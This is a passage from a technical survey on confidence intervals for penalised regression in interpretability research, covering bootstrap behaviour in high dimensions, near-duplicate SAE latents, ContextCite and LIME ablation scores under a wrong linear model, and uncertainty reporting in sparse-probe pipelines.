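Any positive Lasso or ridge penalty keeps the coefficient estimates finite, because the penalty increases without limit as the coefficients grow, while the log-likelihood cannot rise above zero. But when the data are separable, the overall size of the coefficients depends mainly on the penalty. If the classes are separable in the whole population and not just in the sample, the unpenalised target coefficient is infinite, so a confidence interval has no finite value to cover.

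### Penalised regression when features outnumber rows

A penalty makes it possible to fit a regression with more features than rows, but it does not make the bootstrap reliable in that setting. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression with a ridge penalty, assuming that the features are independent and normal, the model is correct, and $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio. It derives the true variance of the estimates, averaged over the coefficients, and the variance that each resampling method would estimate.

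With a light penalty and somewhat more rows than features, they find the same pattern as El Karoui and Purdom: the pairs bootstrap overestimates the variance and the residual bootstrap underestimates it. (One sentence in their survey of related work reverses the two.) With fewer rows than features, both bootstraps underestimate the variance in linear regression. The residual bootstrap underestimates it badly because a barely penalised regression then fits every data point almost exactly, so the residuals are close to zero and the refits contain almost no noise.

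Using the penalty that gives the best predictions reduces these errors considerably, especially for the residual bootstrap, but does not remove them. Collecting more rows does not help if the number of features grows in proportion. Logistic regression behaves similarly, and a stronger penalty also improves its variance estimates when rows are scarce.

Both methods estimate the variance accurately when there are many rows per feature. For ridge regression, the relative error eventually falls in proportion to $(p/n)^2$ for the pairs bootstrap and $p/n$ for the residual bootstrap. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows per feature therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 100 for pairs and 10 for residuals. The pairs bootstrap is much worse at estimating the bias from shrinkage. The true squared bias falls as $(p/n)^2$, but the bootstrap's estimate of it falls as $(p/n)^4$, so the bootstrap misses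 nearly all of the bias.

Clarté and colleagues state their general equations for any convex penalty, including the Lasso, but they work out their comparisons for ridge. Average variance is also a limited guide to Lasso intervals, which depend on how often an estimate is exactly zero. Real activations and latents are neither independent nor normal, and Clarté and colleagues leave structured data and incorrect models to future work.

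### How fast the number of features may grow

$p$ can also grow more slowly than $n$, a case between a fixed $p$ and a fixed ratio $p/n$. *High Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximations in Generalized Linear Models* (Choudhury and Das, 2026) proves that versions of the perturbation and Pearson residual bootstraps work for unpenalised GLMs in this case. If the information about every combination of coefficients stays within fixed bounds, the bootstrap gives the right probabilities for all spherical regions when $p$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/2}$. For all convex regions, which include boxes and ellipsoids, $p$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2/5}$.

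| Rows | $n^{2/5}$ | $n^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 1,000 |

These are growth rates, not cutoffs, so 20 features with 1,000 rows may be fine. But a typical probe is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For 4,096 activations, $n^{1/2}$ reaches $p$ at about 17 million rows, and $n^{2/5}$ at about a billion. Counting each token as a row could give that many, but tokens from the same text are not independent.

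The theorem covers all the coefficients jointly, which is more than most researchers need. For a single coefficient in least squares, Enno Mammen proved in 1993 that the pairs bootstrap works if $p^{1+\delta}/n$ goes to zero for some $\delta > 0$. This lets $p$ grow almost as fast as $n$, but the simulations above show that it matters whether $p$ is small relative to $n$.

Choudhury and Das also treat the Lasso with far more features than rows. They let the penalty grow as $n^{1/2+\tau}$, with $\tau$ between 0 and ¼. This penalty is large enough for the Lasso to select exactly the right features, but it biases the estimates by many standard errors, so a normal distribution centred on the truth is useless. The bootstrap still works, without a cutoff, because the refits select the same features with the same signs. They therefore have the same bias, and subtracting the bootstrap errors removes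 it.

For logistic regression with the usual link, the number of relevant features must grow more slowly than $n^{(1-4\tau)/3}$, and the logarithm of $p$ must grow more slowly than $n^{2\tau}$. With 10,000 rows and $\tau = 1/8$, these expressions are about 4.6 and 10, and a logarithm of 10 corresponds to a $p$ of about 22,000. Thousands of candidate latents may therefore be acceptable, but only if the property depends on a few of them.

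Two further conditions are hard to satisfy with latents. Every relevant coefficient must be well above the estimation error, which excludes the weak effects that cause trouble for thresholding. The irrelevant features must also not resemble the relevant ones too closely, a requirement known as the irrepresentable condition. To check it in linear regression with standardised features, one predicts each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, multiplies each resulting coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's effect, and adds up the products. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1. Suppose a latent for cities in general is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two relevant latents for particular cities, which are uncorrelated with each other. If both relevant latents have positive effects, the sum is 1.4 and the condition fails.

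How serious all this is depends on the regression a researcher actually runs:

| Regression | Features | Rows | Features per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ContextCite example about Antarctica | 98 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Probe on Llama activations, 1,000 texts | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| Probe on an SAE with 16,384 latents, 1,000 texts | 16,384 | 1,000 | 16.4 |
| Probe on 20 latents chosen from other texts, 1,000 texts | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

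Only the last of these is close to the conditions of the fixed-$p$ theorems. The ContextCite case is the easiest to change, since more masks take only computing time, and 980 would give ten masks per feature. For a probe, a researcher can choose a few latents on one set of texts and compute the intervals on another. The target is then each latent's coefficient in a probe that uses only the chosen latents rather than all 16,384.

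### Features that nearly duplicate one another

Intervals can also fail to single out a feature when rows are plentiful, if two features carry nearly the same information. Let two standardised features, A and B, have a correlation of $\rho$, and measure everything in standard errors of a regression on one feature alone. Without a penalty, the standard errors are

$$\text{each coefficient: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad \text{their sum: } \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}} .$$

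For $\rho = 0.99$ these are 7.1 and 1.0. The data determine the combined effect as precisely as if there were a single feature, but only weakly constrain how to divide it between the features.

When two features nearly duplicate each other, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. Suppose feature A has a true coefficient of 10, its near-duplicate B has a true coefficient of 0, and the penalty is 1. Regressions on A alone and on B alone would give average estimates of 10 and 9.9, each with a standard error of 1. In a given study, the Lasso keeps both features only if these two estimates differ by less than about 0.09, but noise makes their difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.14. The Lasso therefore keeps only A in 53% of studies and both features in 38%. In the other 9% it keeps only B and assigns the whole effect to the wrong feature.

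The width of an interval then depends on which feature the Lasso happened to keep. In Harris and Breheny's relaxed Lasso posterior, with 1,000 rows, the effective number of rows is 1,000 for a feature whose near-duplicate was dropped and 20 for one whose near-duplicate was kept. So if the Lasso keeps only A, a 90% interval extends about 1.6 standard errors either side of its centre for A and about 12 for B. If it keeps only B, the widths swap. B's interval then lies around 9, far from its true coefficient of zero, and the analyst can't tell this from its width. The interval is reasonable for B's coefficient in a regression that leaves out A.

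Ridge regression divides the effect between A and B instead, because its squared penalty is smaller for two coefficients of 5 than for one of 10, whereas the Lasso penalty is the same for both. With a ridge penalty that adds 0.1 to the diagonal of the features' correlation matrix, the average estimates in this example are 5.2 for A and 4.3 for B. These estimates vary much less from study to study than the Lasso's, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, but they assign nearly half of the effect to B, which has none. The debiased Lasso avoids both distortions, but its intervals are about seven times as wide.

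To assess whether a pair of duplicate features matters, the analyst can add their two coefficients in every refit and report an interval for the sum. This works when the features are on the same scale and positively correlated. If they have a strong negative correlation, the difference between the coefficients is the well-determined quantity.

As researchers train larger SAEs, a latent for one concept often splits into several latents for narrower versions of it, which they call feature splitting. These narrower latents may be active on different texts, so that they are barely correlated and no longer duplicate one another, but each coefficient is then estimated from fewer texts. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 texts and shifts the response by 0.4 noise standard deviations. With one latent for the concept, the effect is about 4 standard errors. With five latents that cover 20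 texts each, the true value of each coefficient is still 0.4, but the effect is only 1.8 standard errors.

With a penalty of one standard error, the Lasso keeps each of the five latents with probability 0.79 but keeps all five in only about 30% of studies, so the concept seems to depend on different latents from one study to the next. The effects also fall in the range where the thresholded bootstrap covers the truth only about 31% of the time. If a researcher can identify the group before looking at the labels, adding the five latents' values into one feature brings the effect back to about 4 standard errors. The interval then describes the concept rather than any single latent.

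## Attribution scores from ablations when the fitted model is wrong

A linear regression can rarely describe exactly how a language model's answer depends on its document. Two sentences may matter only in combination, or either one may be enough without the other. Researchers who turn ablations into attribution scores fit a linear regression anyway. Their data contain no noise, so the error in a score comes from the regression's failure to match the model's behavior. Even a correct confidence interval for the score can be a poor guide to how the answer would change if someone deleted the sentence.

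### How ablations become scores

ContextCite's regression has one row per ablation mask. Let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original response when the document contains only the parts that the mask $v$ keeps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call these parts sources, and in most of their experiments each source is a sentence. The fitted equation is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j ,$$

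where $v_j$ is 1 if the mask keeps source $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each mask keeps each source with probability ½, independently of the others. The Lasso estimates of the $w_j$ are the attribution scores. In the Antarctica example, with 98 sources and 32 masks, deleting the two most influential sources changes the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so the linear equation fits well in that case.

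A user can also ask about a single statement in the response. Then $f(v)$ is the probability of that statement, given the part of the response before it. Using the same masks and model calls for every statement saves computing time but makes the sampling errors of scores for different statements related.

ContextCite adapts older methods. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction of a classifier. It deletes random sets of input features, records the classifier's score each time, and fits a Lasso that gives more weight to inputs closer to the original. Kernel SHAP, from 2017, is a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with equal weights.

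In datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, the sources are training examples. Each row of the regression corresponds to a network trained on a random subset of the examples, and the response is that network's output on one test input. Retraining the network from different random starting weights would change the response, so the regression has real noise. ContextCite and LIME usually query one fixed network, so their responses have no noise apart from tiny rounding differences.

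### Two outputs with the same scores

A small example shows how a wrong model affects the scores. Suppose a document has two sources, and each mask keeps each source with probability ½. Output A is 2 if both sources are present and 0 otherwise, as when an answer combines a fact from each. Output B is 2 if at least one source is present and 0 otherwise, as when both sources state the same fact. The table gives each output and the prediction of the best-fitting linear equation.

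| Sources kept | Output A | Linear fit to A | Output B | Linear fit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Output A averages 1 over masks that keep the first source and 0 over masks that delete it, so the first source's slope is 1. For output B the averages are 2 and 1, so the slope is also 1. By symmetry, the second source has a slope of 1 for both outputs. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the errors have a variance of 0.25. Each output has a total variance of 0.75, so both fits have an R-squared (the share of the variance that the equation explains) of 2/3. The standard error of each slope is about $1/\sqrt n$ for both outputs.

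ContextCite would therefore give the same scores, fit and intervals for both outputs. But deleting one source from the full document lowers output A by 2 and leaves output B unchanged. Running more masks does not help, because it only narrows the intervals around 1.

The slopes agree only because each mask keeps each source with probability $q = ½$, the value that ContextCite uses. In general, the slopes are $2q$ for output A and $2(1-q)$ for output B. At $q = 0.9$ they are 1.8 and 0.2, which is close to the effect of deleting one source from the full document. With 98 sources and $q = ½$, the number of sources a mask keeps has a standard deviation of about 5, so a mask practically never deletes only a few sentences. The scores therefore measure what a sentence adds to a document that has lost about half of its text.

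Kernel SHAP also gives the same scores for both outputs. Shapley values must add up to the difference between an output's value on the full document and its value on the empty one, which is 2 here, and interchangeable sources must get equal shares. So each source gets a score of 1 for each output.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation to fail when many sources contain the same information. If five sentences state the same fact, each one affects the output only when the mask deletes the other four. Each sentence's slope is therefore $2 \times (½)^4 = 0.125$, although the fact's full effect is 2.

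### Scatter without noise

The outputs have no noise, so the standard error of $1/\sqrt n$ comes from the choice of masks. Deleting the first source lowers output A by 2 if the mask keeps the second source and by 0 if it doesn't, so the estimated slope is about twice the share of masks that keep the second source. Suppose 20 of 32 masks keep the second source, and the first source is present in half of those 20 and half of the other 12. The slope for output A is then 1.25 instead of 1, and the slope for output B is 0.75. A different set of 32 masks would give a different share, and therefore different slopes.

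If the effects of the sources were additive, the share of sources ablated would not matter. Any set of masks large and varied enough to determine the regression would give the same coefficients, so the correct interval would have zero width. When masks outnumber sources, a wide interval is therefore a sign of interactions between sources.

Statisticians have studied this kind of scatter in general. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, split the error of a least-squares estimate into two parts:

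$$\hat\beta - \beta = \big(\hat\beta - \beta(X)\big) + \big(\beta(X) - \beta\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the best-approximation coefficient for the whole population, and $\beta(X)$ is the coefficient that the observed design would give if the responses had no noise. The first part of the error comes from noise, and the second from the particular rows in the sample. With ablations, the first part is zero, so the second is the entire error. The second part disappears if the linear equation is exactly right, or if a repeated study would use the same rows, since the target is then $\beta(X)$. *Assumption Lean Regression* stresses that this second part arises only when the model is wrong and the features are random.

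The residual bootstrap wrongly treats the misfit as random noise. Once the masks are fixed, rerunning the study would reproduce every response exactly. For output A, the fitted value with neither source present is −0.5 and the residuals are 0.5 and −0.5, so the bootstrap response is either 0 or −1, but the real output for that mask is always 0. If the same mask occurs twice in the data, the bootstrap can give it two different responses.

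With ContextCite's masks, the residual bootstrap gives the right standard error for any single least-squares slope when masks greatly outnumber sources. Zeros and ones are equally far from their average of ½, so it doesn't matter which rows the misfits are attached to. It does matter with other masks. At $q = 0.9$, the true standard error of each slope is $1.71/\sqrt n$ for both outputs, but the residual bootstrap gives $0.60/\sqrt n$. A nominal 90% interval then covers the best-approximation coefficient only 44% of the time.

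The pairs bootstrap does not have this fault, because it resamples the masks together with their responses. There is also a formula that gives nearly the same standard errors without resampling. Halbert White proposed it in 1980, and statisticians call it the sandwich estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\, x_i x_i^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of row $i$. The middle term multiplies each squared residual by the features of its own row, so it takes account of where the linear equation fits badly. The usual formula replaces all the squared residuals with their average. Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich estimator is what the pairs bootstrap converges to when each resample contains more and more rows drawn from the same data. Both methods are valid for least squares even if the response has no noise at all,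 provided the rows are independent draws and the number of features stays fixed as rows are added.

Independence is often the hardest condition to meet in interpretability, but it holds here because the researcher draws the masks with a random number generator. The condition that the number of features is fixed is a problem for the Antarctica example, which has three times as many sources as masks.

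Buja and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the usual standard error was 0.32, while the pairs bootstrap gave 0.58 and the sandwich estimator 0.59. The ratio of the coefficient to its standard error therefore fell from 2.8 to about 1.6. For median income, the correction reduced the standard error from 0.19 to 0.11. Ignoring the misfit can therefore make intervals too wide as well as too narrow.

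### What carries over to the Lasso

These results are for least squares, but ContextCite uses the Lasso. Choudhury and Das's theorem for the Lasso with random designs doesn't apply whenever sources interact, because it requires the mean response to follow the model exactly.

For a linear Lasso, there is some reason to expect the perturbation bootstrap to work even when the model is wrong. The limiting distribution of the Lasso's error depends on the noise only through a sum of residuals times features. This sum must have mean zero, which holds by the definition of the best-approximation coefficient. The bootstrap must also reproduce the sum's variance. It should give the same variance as the sandwich estimator, because it multiplies each row's residual by that row's own features. This argument is heuristic, and it doesn't address coefficients just above zero, which cause the same trouble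 as in a correct model.

Researchers who want a firmer basis can run enough masks to do without the Lasso, and use an unpenalised regression with sandwich standard errors.

An even simpler method works with any number of sources, including more sources than masks. Because the masks keep each source independently, the best-approximation slope of a source equals the average response over masks that keep it minus the average over masks that delete it. An ordinary interval for the difference between two averages therefore estimates the right quantity. It is less precise, because the effects of all the other sources add to the scatter. For output A the standard error rises from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1.41/\sqrt n$, and it would rise by more in a document with many influential sentences.

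### What a constant penalty does

Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set the penalty to 0.01, however many masks they run. The function documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear model.Lasso* minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xw\|_2^2 + \alpha\|w\|_1$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. When each mask keeps each source with probability ½, the entries of a mask have a variance of ¼. With many masks, the slope $w$ of a source whose best-approximation slope is 1 then minimises $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14(w-1)^2 + 0.01\,|w|$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 1 - 0.04 = 0.96$.

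As the number of masks grows, the interval from an ordinary pairs bootstrap narrows around 0.96 and eventually excludes 1. The table gives the interval's approximate coverage for either output in the two-source example.

| Masks | Typical 90% interval | How often it covers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 89% |
| 256 | 0.86 to 1.06 | 83% |
| 1,691 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 1% |

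Whether this counts as an error depends on the target. *Models as Approximations II* points out that a penalised fit with a constant penalty defines its own population quantity. The interval is valid for that quantity (0.96) but not for the unpenalised slope.

The corrected perturbation bootstrap, by contrast, moves the interval back up to around 1. It centres the refits on 0.96, each refit shrinks that value by another 0.04, and subtracting the bootstrap errors adds the 0.04 back. A constant penalty breaks one of the conditions of Choudhury and Das's theorem, but the correction still works in this example because both slopes are far enough from zero that their signs are never in doubt.

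The penalty's reduction of 0.04 is trivial for the scores that ContextCite users look at first. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, which uses single words as sources, the word "scoreless" has a score of 14.1. The reduction matters more for weak or shared effects. The five sentences that repeat one fact each have a slope of 0.125, and the penalty removes about a third of it. The penalty also sets any slope below 0.04 to zero, however many masks the researcher runs, so a slope of zero does not show that the source has no effect.

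### How researchers report the sampling error of LIME

LIME's users noticed early that two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that with least squares and many samples, the coefficients from different runs converge to the same limit, which has an explicit formula, and that a feature the network ignores gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. If the network is linear, the average coefficients are proportional to its slopes, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). For a nonlinear network, the limit is the coefficient in the best-fitting linear model, which depends on how LIME samples and weights its inputs.

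The most common way to measure the sampling error is to rerun LIME and compare the results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) computes a 95% interval for each coefficient in every run and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. An index of 1 means that all pairs overlap. Overlap is a lenient test, so the index will miss many moderate differences. If two runs estimate the same coefficient with the same standard error, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only when the estimates are more than 3.9 standard errors apart. This happens in about 0.6% of pairs, not the 5% that the paper gives as the error rate.

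*OptiLIME* (2020) searches for the most stable explanation that still fits the network well enough near the input, as measured by R-squared. The fit requirement matters because it is easy to get a stable explanation that fits poorly. But if the search changes how strongly LIME favours nearby inputs, it also changes the target coefficients, so the most stable explanation may not address the user's original question.

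Repeated runs are still the usual practice. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an application to energy systems, runs LIME ten times with different random seeds and reports the variation in the coefficients. The results were very consistent for fault detection, and less so for predictions of energy use near the boundaries between building types. The paper treats high stability as evidence that LIME has found a good linear approximation. But in the two-source example, ten runs with 10,000 masks each would give slopes within about 0.02 of 1, even though the linear equation is wrong by 0.5 for every mask.

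GLIME, a variant of LIME, samples inputs near the original directly, according to *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), whereas LIME samples widely and then gives most inputs little weight. Sampling directly improves stability, and the gain can be large when there are many sources. For example, if uniform masks over 98 sources are reweighted to imitate a keep probability of 0.6, the weights vary so much that the effective number of masks falls by a factor of about 47. Drawing new masks usually takes less compute for the same precision.

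BayLIME and BayesLIME replace LIME's regression with a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient from a single run. A standard Bayesian linear regression treats departures from the linear equation as independent noise. But a fixed network departs from the equation by the same amount each time it gets the same input, so the ranges can have the same fault as the residual bootstrap when the misfit is larger for some inputs than for others.

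*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) separates variation in LIME's coefficients caused by the choice of inputs from variation caused by uncertainty about the classifier's predictions. It measures the second kind by taking each response from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble of classifiers. Someone explaining one particular network should leave out this second kind, because it describes how the coefficients would vary if the classifier also changed each time the study was repeated.

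The approach closest to White's comes from work on tabular data. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to choose a trained model's most important features, then fit a linear regression to the model's output. Each row is a data point, and the response again has no noise. They describe the coefficients as projections of the model's output and report a version of sandwich standard errors, the R-squared, and the variation of the coefficients across bootstrap refits. They note that the intervals are not adjusted for the choice of features.

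Kim and colleagues also prove that a feature can have a large Shapley importance and a slope of zero. In their example, the output contains the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero. High and low values both raise the output, so no single direction describes the effect. A narrow interval around zero would be correct for the slope, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model ignores the feature.

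Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for the average absolute and average squared Shapley value of a feature. These Shapley values describe the true relationship between the features and the outcome in the population that produced the data. A trained model only helps to estimate that relationship, so the intervals do not describe how a particular network behaves. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which causes a difficulty like the Lasso's, so Whitehouse and colleagues replace the kink with a smooth curve that becomes sharper as data accumulate.

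### Checks that tell the two outputs apart

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users hold out a few masks and test how well the attribution scores predict the results. Their main measure is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random masks. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* acknowledges that linearity may seem a strong assumption, but defends it by saying that linear models often do well on this measure. A high score shows that the coefficients predict the effects of random masks. But in the two-source example the score is 0.82 for both outputs, so the researcher cannot use it to tell which output they have.

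A linear equation can miss important interactions between sources. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compares linear regressions with a more flexible model that allows interactions, with training tasks or example prompts as the sources. The flexible model raised the linear datamodeling score by more than 42% on average for modular arithmetic, and by 25% for a coin-flip task with examples in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower scores for ContextCite when the sources were words, and suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. The linear equation therefore seems safer for questions that a few separate sentences answer than for reasoning tasks.

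Deleting one source at a time from the full document separates the outputs immediately. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score as

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_j\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the document and $s_j$ the deleted source. For 98 sources this takes 99 calls to the model. The result has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence interval. It is on a different scale from ContextCite's scores, however. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.99 to 0.90, the log-probability falls by 0.10 and the logit by 2.40.

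The number of calls is now less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues make the calculation up to 300 times faster by reusing stored computations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and replacing the large model with a smaller one. The last two shortcuts introduce errors that an interval for sampling error would not include. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) derives how many calls are enough to guarantee an approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model's output meets a stability condition.

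Leave-one-out scores have the opposite weakness to ContextCite's. For output B, both sources score zero, although deleting both lowers the output by 2. Random masks detect such duplicates because they often delete one and keep the other. The two methods are therefore more informative together. A source with a clear slope but a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a duplicate, and a source whose leave-one-out score is much larger than its slope probably works in combination with another.

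A researcher can also measure the interaction directly. Adding the product $v_1v_2$ to the regression makes the fit perfect for both outputs, with a coefficient of 2 for output A and −2 for output B. The 98 sources form 4,753 such products, too many to estimate from a few dozen masks. But a researcher could use a first set of masks to find the five most important sources, then run all 32 combinations of those five with the rest of the document in place. This second step takes as many calls as ContextCite used for the Antarctica question and gives all the interactions among the five without sampling error. It would still miss a source that the first step overlooked.

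### The wrong link function in a probe

Logistic probes have a related problem, although their labels are noisy, unlike the outputs in an ablation study. If the logit is the wrong link function, the target coefficient depends on which texts the researcher collects.

Mistakes in the labels are enough to cause this. Suppose the odds that a text has some property follow a logistic regression exactly, with a coefficient of 2 on a feature $x$. A labeller then gives 5% of the texts the wrong label at random. The probability of a label of one becomes

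$$0.05 + 0.90\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}},$$

which never falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95. No logistic regression has this shape. If half the texts have $x = 1$ and half have $x = -1$, the best-fitting logistic coefficient is 1.68. If the values are 3 and −3, it is 0.97. With correct labels, it would be 2 in both cases.

Two researchers who probe the same layer of the same network could therefore get narrow intervals that do not overlap, just because one collected more extreme texts. Each interval can still be valid for the collection it came from.

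*Models as Approximations II* calls a coefficient well specified if its value would be the same for every distribution of the features, provided the relationship between features and response does not change. The definition applies to each coefficient separately, so a regression can be well specified for one feature and not for another. For an unpenalised logistic regression on independent texts, the pairs bootstrap and the corresponding sandwich formula still give valid intervals for the best-approximation coefficient when the link is wrong. The theorem for the logistic Lasso does not extend to a wrong link. The Pearson residual bootstrap has an additional weakness, because it takes the variance of each label from the fitted probability, which is also wrong.

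By the same definition, reweighting the texts should not change a well-specified coefficient, as long as the weights depend only on the features. To test this, *Models as Approximations II* suggests centring the weights on a low value of the feature, refitting, and repeating with the centre at successively higher values. If the coefficient is well specified, a plot of it against the centre should be roughly flat, and bootstrap refits show how much it would vary by chance. In the Los Angeles data, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative among tracts where that percentage was low and positive among tracts where it was high. The ordinary regression gave a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, which an analyst would normally read as no clear effect.

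## Sparse probe weights and how their uncertainty is reported

Before fitting an L1-penalised probe, a researcher has usually reduced each text to one row of features, rescaled the features, discarded most of them and chosen a penalty. Most of these steps depend on the sample, so their results would differ in a repeated study. A bootstrap that repeats only the final regression omits that variation. Published work on sparse probes reports uncertainty mostly about the probe's accuracy or the list of selected features, and rarely about the weights.

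### From activations to weights

A text has one activation vector per token, which the researcher has to pool into one row. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last token's vector. This is simple, but the last token can carry irrelevant information. In the paper's dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one latent fired mainly on punctuation but still separated the two classes fairly well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period.

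*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols, instead uses the first 512 tokens of each protocol and counts a latent as present if its value ranks in the top 24 on any of them. With this kind of pooling, a feature partly measures text length. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens is present in 39% of 50-token texts and 99% of 500-token texts.

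The next step is to put the features on a common scale. Shen instead fits the probe directly to features coded as zeros and ones, with $\lambda = 20$ in the notation used here, on 6,000 trials of which about half ended early. If all other weights are zero, the Lasso gives a concept a nonzero weight only when the number of early endings among trials with that concept differs from the expected number by more than 20. A concept present in 1,500 trials therefore needs 771 early endings (51%), while one present in 60 trials needs 51 (85%). Standardising the features first would require both concepts to differ from the expected number by the same number of standard errors.

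Researchers often filter the latents before fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, out of up to a million. They use raw latent values, which favours latents with a large scale. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, standardise the latents before applying the same kind of filter, and keep between 16 and 256.

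Researchers choose the penalty in several ways:

- Kantamneni and colleagues try ten values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^5$ and keep the one that predicts best on validation data. Neighbouring values differ by a factor of about 13. In the one-coefficient example, going from a penalty of 0.1 standard errors to 1.3 raises the probability that an irrelevant feature gets a weight of zero from 8% to 81%.
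- Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain. If more than 20 latents are related to the outcome, keeping the number at 20 as texts are added makes $\lambda$ grow in proportion to $n$, so the weights stay too small.
- Shen keeps the penalty per row constant, which also makes $\lambda$ proportional to $n$. In an experiment with 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 trials, the probe kept 279, 283, 236 and 162 concepts.

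The theory predicts the fall in Shen's counts. Considered alone, an irrelevant concept that appears in a quarter of trials gets a nonzero weight with probability 0.67 at 750 trials and 0.23 at 6,000. The number of nonzero weights is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts are related to the outcome.

### Repeating every step in the bootstrap

The filter causes the most trouble because it uses the labels. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts and 16,384 latents, none of them related to the label. Each latent's difference between the classes, divided by its standard error, is roughly a standard normal draw. The 16 largest in absolute value will all exceed about 3.3. If the researcher bootstraps an ordinary regression on these 16 as if they had been chosen in advance, nearly all of the 90% intervals will exclude zero. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same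 objection to choosing latents by their correlation with task labels.

A bootstrap of the whole analysis would go as follows:

1. Draw $n$ texts with replacement. Each text brings its label and all its tokens, so that tokens from one text stay together.
2. Pool the tokens. The researcher can reuse the stored values unless the pooling rule was itself learned from the labels, in which case it has to be learned again.
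3. Recompute each latent's mean and standard deviation, and standardise.
4. Recompute the differences between the classes and keep the top $k$ latents.
5. Choose the penalty again by cross-validation, with all copies of a text in the same fold.
6. Fit the probe, convert the weights back to the original units, and record a zero for every latent that the filter or the Lasso dropped.
7. Measure the refitted probe's accuracy on the texts that were not drawn.
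8. Repeat about 1,000 times.

The precaution in step 5 matters because a resample contains duplicates. Without it, with ten folds, about 59% of the texts in a validation fold would also appear in the training folds, and cross-validation would favour probes that memorised them. A latent that fires in only three texts is missing from 5% of resamples. Its standard deviation there is zero, so step 3 cannot standardise it, and step 6 should count its weight as zero.

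In the example with 16,384 irrelevant latents, the filter's choice is unstable when it is repeated on each resample. The resampled differences contain the original noise plus new noise, so the cutoff for the top 16 rises from 3.3 to about 4.7. A typical chosen latent, with an original difference of 3.6, exceeds the new cutoff in about one refit in seven.

The full procedure still doesn't give valid intervals for the weights. Without a penalty, the usual construction would give that latent a 90% interval from about 2.0 to 7.2 standard errors, although the true value is zero. The refits take the observed difference of 3.6 as the true difference, and the naive bootstrap fails with the Lasso for the same reason. Choudhury and Das's perturbation bootstrap corrects this for the final regression, but their theorem assumes that the features and the penalty are fixed in advance. The full procedure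 is useful for showing how much the selected latents and the accuracy vary, but choosing the latents on other texts is safer for an interval on a weight.

### What published pipelines report

| Pipeline | How it chooses latents | Uncertainty it reports | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Largest class differences, then an L1 probe | 95% intervals for the average change in predictive performance | Accuracy |
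| Movva and colleagues | L1 penalty set to leave 20 latents | Significance tests on new texts | Coefficients of written descriptions |
| Feldman and colleagues | Largest class differences, then an L1 probe | Median rank of each latent over several fits | Selection |
| Shen | Every nonzero weight in most tasks | 95% intervals for changes in accuracy | Accuracy |

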